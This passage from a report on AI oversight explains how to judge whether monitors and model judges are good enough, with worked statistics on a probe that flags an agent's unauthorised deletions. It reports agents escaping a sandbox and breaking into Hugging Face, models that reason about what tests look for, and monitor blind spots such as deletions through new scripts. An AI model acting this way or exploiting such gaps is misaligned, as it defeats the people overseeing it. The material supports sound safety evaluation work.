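The first term is 0.25/20,000, or 0.0000125. In the second, the difference is 0 for 90 per cent of replies and 1 or −1 for the rest, so its variance is about 0.1, and dividing by 200 gives 0.0005. The standard error is the square root of the total, about 0.023. Without the judge, the company would need about 490 expert checks instead of 200 to get the same standard error. Having the judge mark 20 million replies instead of 20,000 would hardly reduce it, because nearly all of it comes from the 200 checks.

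The correction is valid however poor the judge is, so it is one way to use predictions in reaching a certified conclusion. But the replies that experts check must be a random sample of the same population. If they check only the replies the judge rejected, they will miss every incorrect reply it accepted.

A different correction uses the judge's error rates. If the judge passes a share u of correct replies and a share v of incorrect ones, and the true share of correct replies is b, then the judge passes bu + (1 − b)v of all replies. Solving for b gives

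b = (judge's pass rate − v)/(u − v).

With a pass rate of 55 per cent, u = 0.95 and v = 0.15, b is 50 per cent. If v is really 0.10, b is 53 per cent, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the company knows the rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that includes both rates in the estimate and can let them differ between kinds of output.

Prediction-powered inference is of little use for counting very rare events. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and a classifier has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A random check of 200 actions would almost certainly include no harmful ones, so the correction would measure only false alarms. Its standard error would be about 0.7 percentage points, 70 times the rate of harmful actions.

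### The limit on model judges

How much a judge can help depends on the correlation ρ between its marks and the experts' marks. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited marks from the judge, no unbiased method can make n checks worth more than

n/(1 − ρ²)

checks. In the example above, ρ is 0.8, so 200 checks can be worth at most 556.

Their main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most one half, so no method of this kind can save more than half of the expert checks. The result covers yes-or-no marks on question-answering tests, comparisons between two models' replies, and safety tests. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give scores on a continuous scale.

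For example, if a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge that passes every reply will agree with the experts on 90 per cent of them but provide no information. The table shows the value of 200 expert checks when a judge with 90 per cent agreement marks 20,000 more replies. The last column uses a tuned version of the method, which averages the corrected estimate and the experts' own average, weighted to minimise the variance.

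| Model's success rate | Judge's mistakes | Plain correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Evenly split | 488 checks | 546 checks |
| 90% | Evenly split | 178 checks | 249 checks |
| 90% | All are correct replies that it fails | 197 checks | 357 checks |

The same rate of agreement is much less useful for the better model. In the second and third rows, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge, because it adds more noise than it removes. The third row shows the most favourable pattern of mistakes for a 90 per cent model, but the gain is still only about 1.8-fold.

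This is often the case in safety tests. If a model behaves safely in 99 per cent of replies, a judge would have to agree with the experts on more than 99 per cent of replies to save over half of the expert checks.

Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge usually saved less expert marking in practice than the limit allows. On two benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench, a judge more than halved the number of expert marks needed only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. A company evaluating a small, older agent with the best current model may therefore need far fewer expert marks, but a developer evaluating a new model that is better than any available judge will not.

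Without correction, a weaker judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Models A and B both get the same 80 right, plus 5 more for A and 10 more for B. A differs from the judge on 5 questions and B on 10, so the judge gives A 95 per cent and B 90 per cent, although their true scores are 85 and 90. Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B, which is 79 per cent accurate on MMLU, to mark ten of the best models, the ranking was still very different from the true one.

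### Choosing which cases to check

A surrogate can also guide which cases to check, which makes each check more informative. Suppose a company has 1,000 replies and can check 50. A surrogate flags 100 of the replies as doubtful. Unknown to the company, 40 per cent of these and 1 per cent of the other 900 are wrong, so the overall error rate is 4.9 per cent.

If the company checks 25 replies from each group, it will find errors in about 20 per cent of them, which greatly overstates the overall error rate. It can correct this by weighting each group by its share of all replies, 0.1 for the doubtful group and 0.9 for the other. The standard error is then 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for 50 replies chosen at random.

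Active testing uses this idea. It usually gives each case its own probability of being selected and, like importance sampling, weights the results to correct for the unequal probabilities. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after each new label, which is impractical with large language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) instead used a fixed surrogate, a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and selected cases with probability proportional to the loss that the surrogate predicted for the target model.

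A Llama-2 surrogate with 7 billion weights worked well even for a much larger target with 70 billion. With Llama-2 surrogates of 7 and 70 billion weights, the error in the estimated loss was typically 25 to 50 per cent lower than with random selection, with a median reduction of 32 per cent. If the median refers to squared error, which the study used to measure performance, random selection would need about 47 per cent more labels to match it. The researchers could also choose cases without running the target, by selecting those where the surrogate was uncertain.

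Berrada and colleagues also tested a method that uses the surrogate's predicted labels to calculate the result, not just to choose cases. With a fixed surrogate, it did much worse than the weighted method on most datasets. A poor surrogate makes the weighted method less efficient but doesn't bias it, while any error in the predicted labels directly affects the other method's result.

The weighted method failed badly in one setting, when it used the 70-billion-weight surrogate to select movie-review sentences for a target of the same size. Many of the dataset's labels were wrong. A good surrogate predicts almost no loss on an easy sentence, so the method rarely selects that sentence but gives it a large weight when it does. If the label is wrong, that large weight is applied to a large false error. The smaller surrogate did not have this problem.

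Performance recovered when the researchers removed the sentences on which the target had the highest loss. About two-thirds of the 136 sentences removed by the stricter version of this filter had wrong labels, but the rest included some of the target's real mistakes. A company paying for new labels couldn't apply the filter before getting them, but it could have a second expert check any result with an unusually large weight.

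Most of these tests used short texts with two or three possible labels. On the harder MMLU questions, active testing still usually did better than random selection, but its advantage shrank or disappeared for the strongest target.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Developers test new models on dozens of benchmarks and have complete results for many older models. Benchmark prediction uses the older results to estimate a new model's score from its answers to a few questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results for at least 84 models on each. Each method used a new model's answers to only 50 questions.

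When the new models were chosen at random from the same group as the old ones, most methods predicted the full score more accurately than the average on 50 random questions did. A simple method, fitting a regression to the older models' results on 50 random questions, did nearly as well as any and reduced the average error by 37 per cent. Repeating this 10,000 times and keeping the best set of questions raised the reduction to 42 per cent. Well-known methods that choose the questions in more elaborate ways did worse, so most of the benefit came from the regression.

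Zhang and colleagues then treated the weaker models as the old ones and the strongest as the new ones, as happens when a developer releases a model better than any before it. None of the existing methods consistently beat the simple average.

As a simplified example, suppose older models' scores average 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a model's score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points. The best prediction for a similar model moves its 50-question score about two-thirds of the way towards 60, the same correction that Smith and Winkler recommend for overrated options. This reduces the typical error from about 7 points to 4. But if a new model's true score is 85 per cent, the same rule predicts about 69 on average, while the uncorrected score would average 85, with a standard error of 5 points.

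One method improved on the simple average both for new models similar to the older ones and for stronger ones. It predicts the new model's result on each unused question from the older models' results on that question, then corrects the total by the average prediction error on the 50 questions used. This is essentially prediction-powered inference, with the older models' results supplying the predictions. The gains were modest and shrank as the new models became better than the old ones.

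*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) predicts models' scores on whole benchmarks they have never been run on. It collects public scores for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which cover 23 per cent of the possible pairs, and estimates the rest. The method gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two numbers. To predict a score, it multiplies the corresponding numbers, adds the products, and converts the sum to a percentage with the same function that turns a probe's sum into a score. For example, a model with the numbers (1, 0.5) and a benchmark with (2, −1) give 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, or a predicted score of 82 per cent. Two numbers are enough because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

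The researchers hid known scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. The median error fell to 3.93 points when they started from a chosen set of five benchmarks, although they selected those five using the same table of scores. For 27 newly released models, the median error was 4.83 points when they used five of each model's own scores and otherwise only scores from before its release.

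That last result doesn't necessarily contradict the failure that Zhang and colleagues found, because the two tests are quite different. Five complete benchmarks provide far more information about a new model than 50 questions do. A new model also isn't always better than all earlier ones, since companies often release small or inexpensive models.

Half of the predictions for new models were also off by more than 4.83 points, and leading models often differ by only a few points. Predictions this accurate can help a developer decide which benchmarks to run, but not which of two leading models is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that the completed table ranks 92 per cent of pairs correctly, but this figure allows a margin of five points in the true scores.

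The public scores come from different sources, and the choice of testing software alone can change a score by more than five points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also stress that a predictable score doesn't make a benchmark unnecessary, because running it can show where a model fails or whether its training data included the questions. For example, if a developer accidentally trained a model on a benchmark's answers, the model could score far above the prediction, and nobody would know without running the benchmark.

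## When an approximation is good enough for oversight

Whether a surrogate is good enough depends on what people will do with its outputs. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, objected to calling a simulation valid once its correlation with historical data passed a fixed threshold, and pointed to decision theory as the alternative.

### Adequacy for purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker gives a fuller account in *Model Evaluation* (2020), distinguishing two senses in which a model can be adequate for a purpose. In the first, using the model on one particular occasion achieves the purpose. In the second, using it is very likely to achieve the purpose whenever a certain kind of user applies it in a certain way and in certain circumstances. A monitor that catches today's unauthorised deletion is adequate in the first sense. An operator who wants to rely on it next month needs it to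 be adequate in the second sense, and one success is little evidence that it is.

Whether an approximation is good enough therefore depends on who uses it, how they use it and in what circumstances, as well as on how well it represents its target. A probe with an excellent AUROC can fail because reviewers don't understand its scores, because the operator averages them over a very long text, or because alerts arrive when nobody is on duty. Errors in one part of a model may also do no harm if a later step corrects them. For example, a probe that flags far too much can still be a good first stage if a more careful monitor then checks what it flags.

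Climate scientists have judged their models by purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some models in CMIP6, a large collection of climate models, less weight or none when estimating future warming, but did not do so for some other variables.

Esposito and Picchiami, in *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, turn the idea into a numerical test. They estimated, to within 2 per cent, how far the water level in a simulated tank strays from its target on average. Simulation alone took about 60,600 runs and six hours. They instead fitted a surrogate to 1,000 runs and used about 4,500 more to estimate its average relative error, which was 1.14 per cent. Because this was within the tolerance, they used the surrogate for the remaining runs, and the whole procedure took 32 minutes. Their method rejects any surrogate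 whose estimated error exceeds the tolerance, so an engineer who needed the answer to within 1 per cent could not have used this one. The certificate also covers only an average, so determining whether the tank could ever overflow would require different evidence.

That was a direct test, because Esposito and Picchiami drew the test cases from the same scenarios in which they would use the surrogate. Direct tests are sometimes unacceptable. For example, scientists should not have to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to find out whether a model predicts the spread of radioactive material. They can test the model on other materials in other places, but Parker warns that success on simple terrain may support the model only weakly if the land around the reactor is more complex. Testing a monitor on staged attacks is indirect in the same way.

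### Purposes that are too loose

One objection to this account is that people can choose a purpose so vague that almost any model is adequate for it. If a company approved a monitor for "supporting oversight", it would be hard to show that the approval was a mistake. Even if the monitor missed a serious incident, the company could say it had only meant the monitor to suggest cases to review.

Parker's answer to another critic, Joel Katzav, might seem to encourage this. Katzav doubted that anyone could show climate models to be adequate for predicting long-term changes within stated margins. Parker replied that evaluators could then consider an easier purpose, such as revealing what might happen.

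A model can be evaluated for an easier purpose, as long as it is then approved only for that purpose. A model approved for revealing possibilities can't support a forecast, and a monitor approved for suggesting cases can't support a claim that it has found them all. Parker also expects evaluators to define success before they judge a model, and she allows the required chance of success to depend on how important the purpose is. For a monitor, success could mean that at least 20 of the 200 highest-scoring actions each day are harmful, which is specific enough that the monitor could fail.

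Someone must still choose the monitor's purpose, and its builder has an interest in choosing one that is easy to achieve. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that scientific assessment should consider practical goals as well as the pursuit of knowledge. If they are right, the people a missed case would harm have a good claim to a say in what the monitor must achieve.

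### The steps of ASME V&V 40

Engineers have a procedure for this kind of judgement. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for assessing computer models of medical devices. (V&V stands for verification and validation.) Its main steps also fit a probe that checks an agent's commands:

1. State the question. Should the program run this deletion command?
2. State the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering the question. The probe scores every deletion command in a customer database, and the program holds any command that scores above 0.8 until the user confirms it.
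3. Judge the model's influence, meaning how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence. Here it is high, because nobody checks a command that scores below 0.8.
4. Judge the consequence of a wrong decision. It is moderate if the operator has a recent backup and severe otherwise.
5. Decide how much evidence the combination of influence and consequence requires, gather it, and judge whether it is enough.

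The standard divides the evidence into more than a dozen factors, such as the quality of the software and the similarity between the tests and the context of use. For each factor, the team chooses a level of rigour to match the risk. For example, the team might accept a single test sample, require several, or require enough to support a statistical conclusion. The standard does not set an accuracy that every model must reach.

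An operator can reduce the model's influence without changing the model. If a person reviewed every deletion command regardless of its score, the operator could accept weaker evidence about the probe. This would work only if the reviewer examined the commands, because approving whatever the probe had passed would leave its influence unchanged.

### How the FDA uses this reasoning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted much of this approach in its November 2023 guidance on simulations in medical-device applications. Suppose a manufacturer simulates the stress on the frame of an artificial heart valve. The simulation needs stronger evidence behind it if it replaces laboratory tests than if it only helps the manufacturer choose which valve size to test. The guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms but not models learned from data.

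In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It asks companies to define the question and the context of use, assess the risk based on the model's influence on the decision and the consequence of a wrong decision, and plan how to establish the model's credibility. Companies then carry out the plan, document the results and any departures, and determine whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

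The draft illustrates the risk assessment with two imaginary drugs. The first has a life-threatening side effect, and a model's output determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The risk is high because the decision depends on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone. For the second drug, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume. A wrong volume could also harm patients, but the manufacturer independently measures a sample of vials before release, so less depends on the model.

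If the evidence is insufficient, the company can provide other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the proposed use. Some of these remedies turn a rejection into an approval without changing the model.

The document was still a draft at the end of 2025, and a final version may differ in detail. Neither version would bind companies, because FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and creates no legal duties. US law does cover a related problem, how to update AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan that lists future changes and the test for each. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

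### Open contexts of use

These procedures require someone to write down the context of use. The heart-valve simulation concerns one device, and trained engineers run it. A general-purpose agent might edit spreadsheets or administer servers, and its developer doesn't know what customers will connect it to. The developer therefore can't say how serious a missed action would be or which test cases would be representative.

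Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, finds a related difficulty in microbiome research. She argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard for evaluation when the people who produce data are separate from those who use it. A developer that supplies a monitor with a general-purpose model is in a similar position to those data producers.

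An operator can still follow part of the procedure by approving narrower uses. The developer would publish detection and false-alarm rates for particular kinds of action, and each operator would judge whether those rates are good enough for its own service. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk, so that an agent that runs compliance checks on loans is monitored more than one that summarises meeting notes. But if the second agent can also send email or run code, it may do things that its level of monitoring was not meant to cover. The operator has to restrict the agent's tools to keep the context of use as narrow as the one it approved.

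*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a smaller model given more reasoning effort can match a larger model's capabilities and be easier to monitor, though it uses more compute. An operator who later reduced the reasoning effort to save money could weaken its monitor, even without changing any weights.

Sometimes nobody can confidently judge whether an approximation is good enough. Parker, in a later handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation*, lists limited observations and opaque models among the reasons. The V&V 40 procedure still shows what evidence is missing, and an operator can reduce the monitor's influence until the existing evidence is enough.

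### One monitor and four tasks

The agent service in the earlier example handles a million actions a day. Suppose 10,000 of these are deletions, and 100 of those are harmful because no user asked for them. As before, a probe flags 90 of the 100 harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, which gives 9,999 false alarms. But 990 of these are for the 9,900 legitimate deletions, which resemble the harmful ones, so the false-alarm rate for deletions is 10 per cent.

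The operator could use this probe for four tasks:

| Task | Error that matters | Tolerable delay | Evidence required | What voids the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order cases for human review | Harmful actions ranked too low for anyone to read | Until the backup expires | Reviewers' findings among top-scoring and random actions | A model update, or a marked fall in the share of reviewed cases that are harmful |
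| Block an action | Missed deletions, and legitimate ones held up | A fraction of a second, before the command runs | Both error rates, measured on deletion commands | A model update, a new kind of deletion command, or a change in the costs |
| Report how often the behaviour occurs | Bias in the count | Weeks | Expert checks on random samples of flagged and unflagged actions | A change in what users request or in how experts define harm |
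| Declare the behaviour absent | A single miss | Any, if the verdict precedes the decision that relies on it | A detection rate for every form the behaviour could take, and a review of every alarm | One confirmed case, or any change to the model, its tools or its inputs |

**Ordering cases.** Suppose two reviewers can read 200 actions a day, and 40 of the 200 actions with the highest probe scores are unauthorised deletions. If the reviewers chose actions at random, they would find one about every 50 days. The probe is clearly good enough for this task, even though 60 of the day's harmful actions go unread. Its scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, and a single day's reviews provide most of the evidence that it is good enough. If reviewers start finding fewer deletions, the probe may have become out of date or the agent may have improved, so the operator should also have someone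 read a random sample of deletion commands.

**Blocking.** *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* points out that a monitor has to be fast to prevent misbehaviour, but can be slow if it only has to detect it. The probe is fast enough, because its score is ready before the program runs the command. Whether it is accurate enough depends on what a false alarm costs. If the operator applies it only to deletion commands, it stops 90 harmful ones and holds up 990 legitimate ones. If each harmful deletion would cost $50, blocking saves money as long as a false alarm costs less than about $4.50. A false alarm would cost less than that if the user only has to click to confirm the command, but could cost more if every held command stops a factory.

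The overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would be misleading here. The operator needs a threshold certified on legitimate deletions, using the method described earlier, and a detection rate measured on harmful ones. If the probe caught 45 out of 50 independent and representative harmful deletions, the operator could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 80 per cent of all such deletions.

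**Reporting a rate.** The probe flags 10,089 actions a day, about a hundred times the number of harmful ones. The operator can correct the count using the probe's error rates, but the result is very sensitive to them. If the operator uses a false-alarm rate of 0.99 per cent instead of 1.00 per cent, the corrected count rises from 100 to about 210. For a behaviour that occurred in 5 per cent of actions, the same mistake would hardly matter.

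Expert checks give a more reliable answer. Checking 2,000 of the flagged actions would show that flagged actions include about 90 harmful ones a day, give or take 40. If experts also checked 3,000 unflagged actions and found no harm, by the rule of three there could still be nearly 1,000 harmful actions among the rest. The operator could report a minimum with some confidence, but a useful maximum would take many more checks.

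A test can be useful for comparing models even when it mismeasures how often they behave a certain way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test underestimated how often they do so. But models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use.

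Suppose reviewers read all of a day's alarms and find no unauthorised deletions. If the probe misses each such deletion independently with a probability of 10 per cent, it would miss both of two deletions only 1 per cent of the time, so the operator could be fairly sure that there was at most one. But reading all the alarms would take about 101 people if each can read 100 a day. If two reviewers read only the top 200 actions, they would catch each unauthorised deletion 40 per cent of the time. If they found none, the operator could be fairly sure only that there were no more than five.

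A larger problem is that the 90 per cent detection rate comes from familiar kinds of deletion. If the agent started deleting data through scripts it had written the day before, the probe might miss every case. There could then be any number of deletions on a day without genuine alarms. A clean record for one day also wouldn't show that the agent won't delete anything the next day.

The same probe can therefore be good enough to order cases for review but not to show that a behaviour is absent. If it only orders cases and ranks a harmful action too low, the reviewers are no worse off than without a probe, unless someone starts treating unread actions as safe. If the operator declares the behaviour absent, one missed harmful action makes the declaration false. The declaration also depends on how the probe performs on cases nobody thought to test, whereas ordering requires good performance on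 typical cases.

The operator can still make a narrower statement, for example that reviewers found no deletions of three named kinds in last week's logs, and that the probe detects about 90 per cent of such deletions. If that isn't enough, it may be better to remove the agent's permission to delete data. The claim would then depend on the database's access controls, which are much easier to check than a neural network.

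How much remaining doubt to accept is a separate decision. During the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than figures supplied by seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

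### What overseers ask for now

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. The primer is introductory, and developers don't have to follow it. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements, though best practice could later inform formal standards.

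AISI's test results are a reason to put an expiry date on any approval of a monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. An operator that approved a monitor for one model should not assume that the next model will be as easy to monitor.

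No binding rule appears to specify how accurate or fast a monitor of AI agents must be. The EU's AI Act comes closest. As Srikumar and Nguyen note, it requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk systems. It also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but it sets no detection rate, false-alarm rate or response time. The oversight and accuracy requirements had not yet taken effect in late 2026. They apply mainly to particular uses, such as assessing creditworthiness. This approach fits Parker's account better than a single threshold for every system would.

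Some laws set deadlines for reporting incidents rather than detecting them. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer whose monitor took a month to detect it could still meet that deadline.

In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST and two US security agencies also issued key practices for handling incidents while training and testing highly capable agents. The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company executive. The executive objects that this omits the accounts and access tokens through which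 a deployed agent acts.

Industry groups and researchers have asked for more definite measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends developing standards for how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside a company test six claims about its monitors, including that they cover every internal use and would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. To test the claim about detection, an evaluator would need the developer to state which kinds of behaviour the claim includes, what share of cases the monitors should catch, and how soon.

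For now, the most specific figures come from developers' descriptions of their own systems. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's current system, in which probes screen activity first and language models examine what the probes flag. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes don't flag also gets further review. In the deletion example, that sample would include about 49,500 actions a day and would contain, on average, one missed deletion every two days. OpenAI sends activity from its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding agents straight to the language models. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity.

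Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than a new attack would be, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. In September, the system flagged a real breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Eighteen minutes is soon enough to stop an intrusion that takes 30 hours, but an agent that takes ten actions a second could delete a lot of data in 18 minutes.
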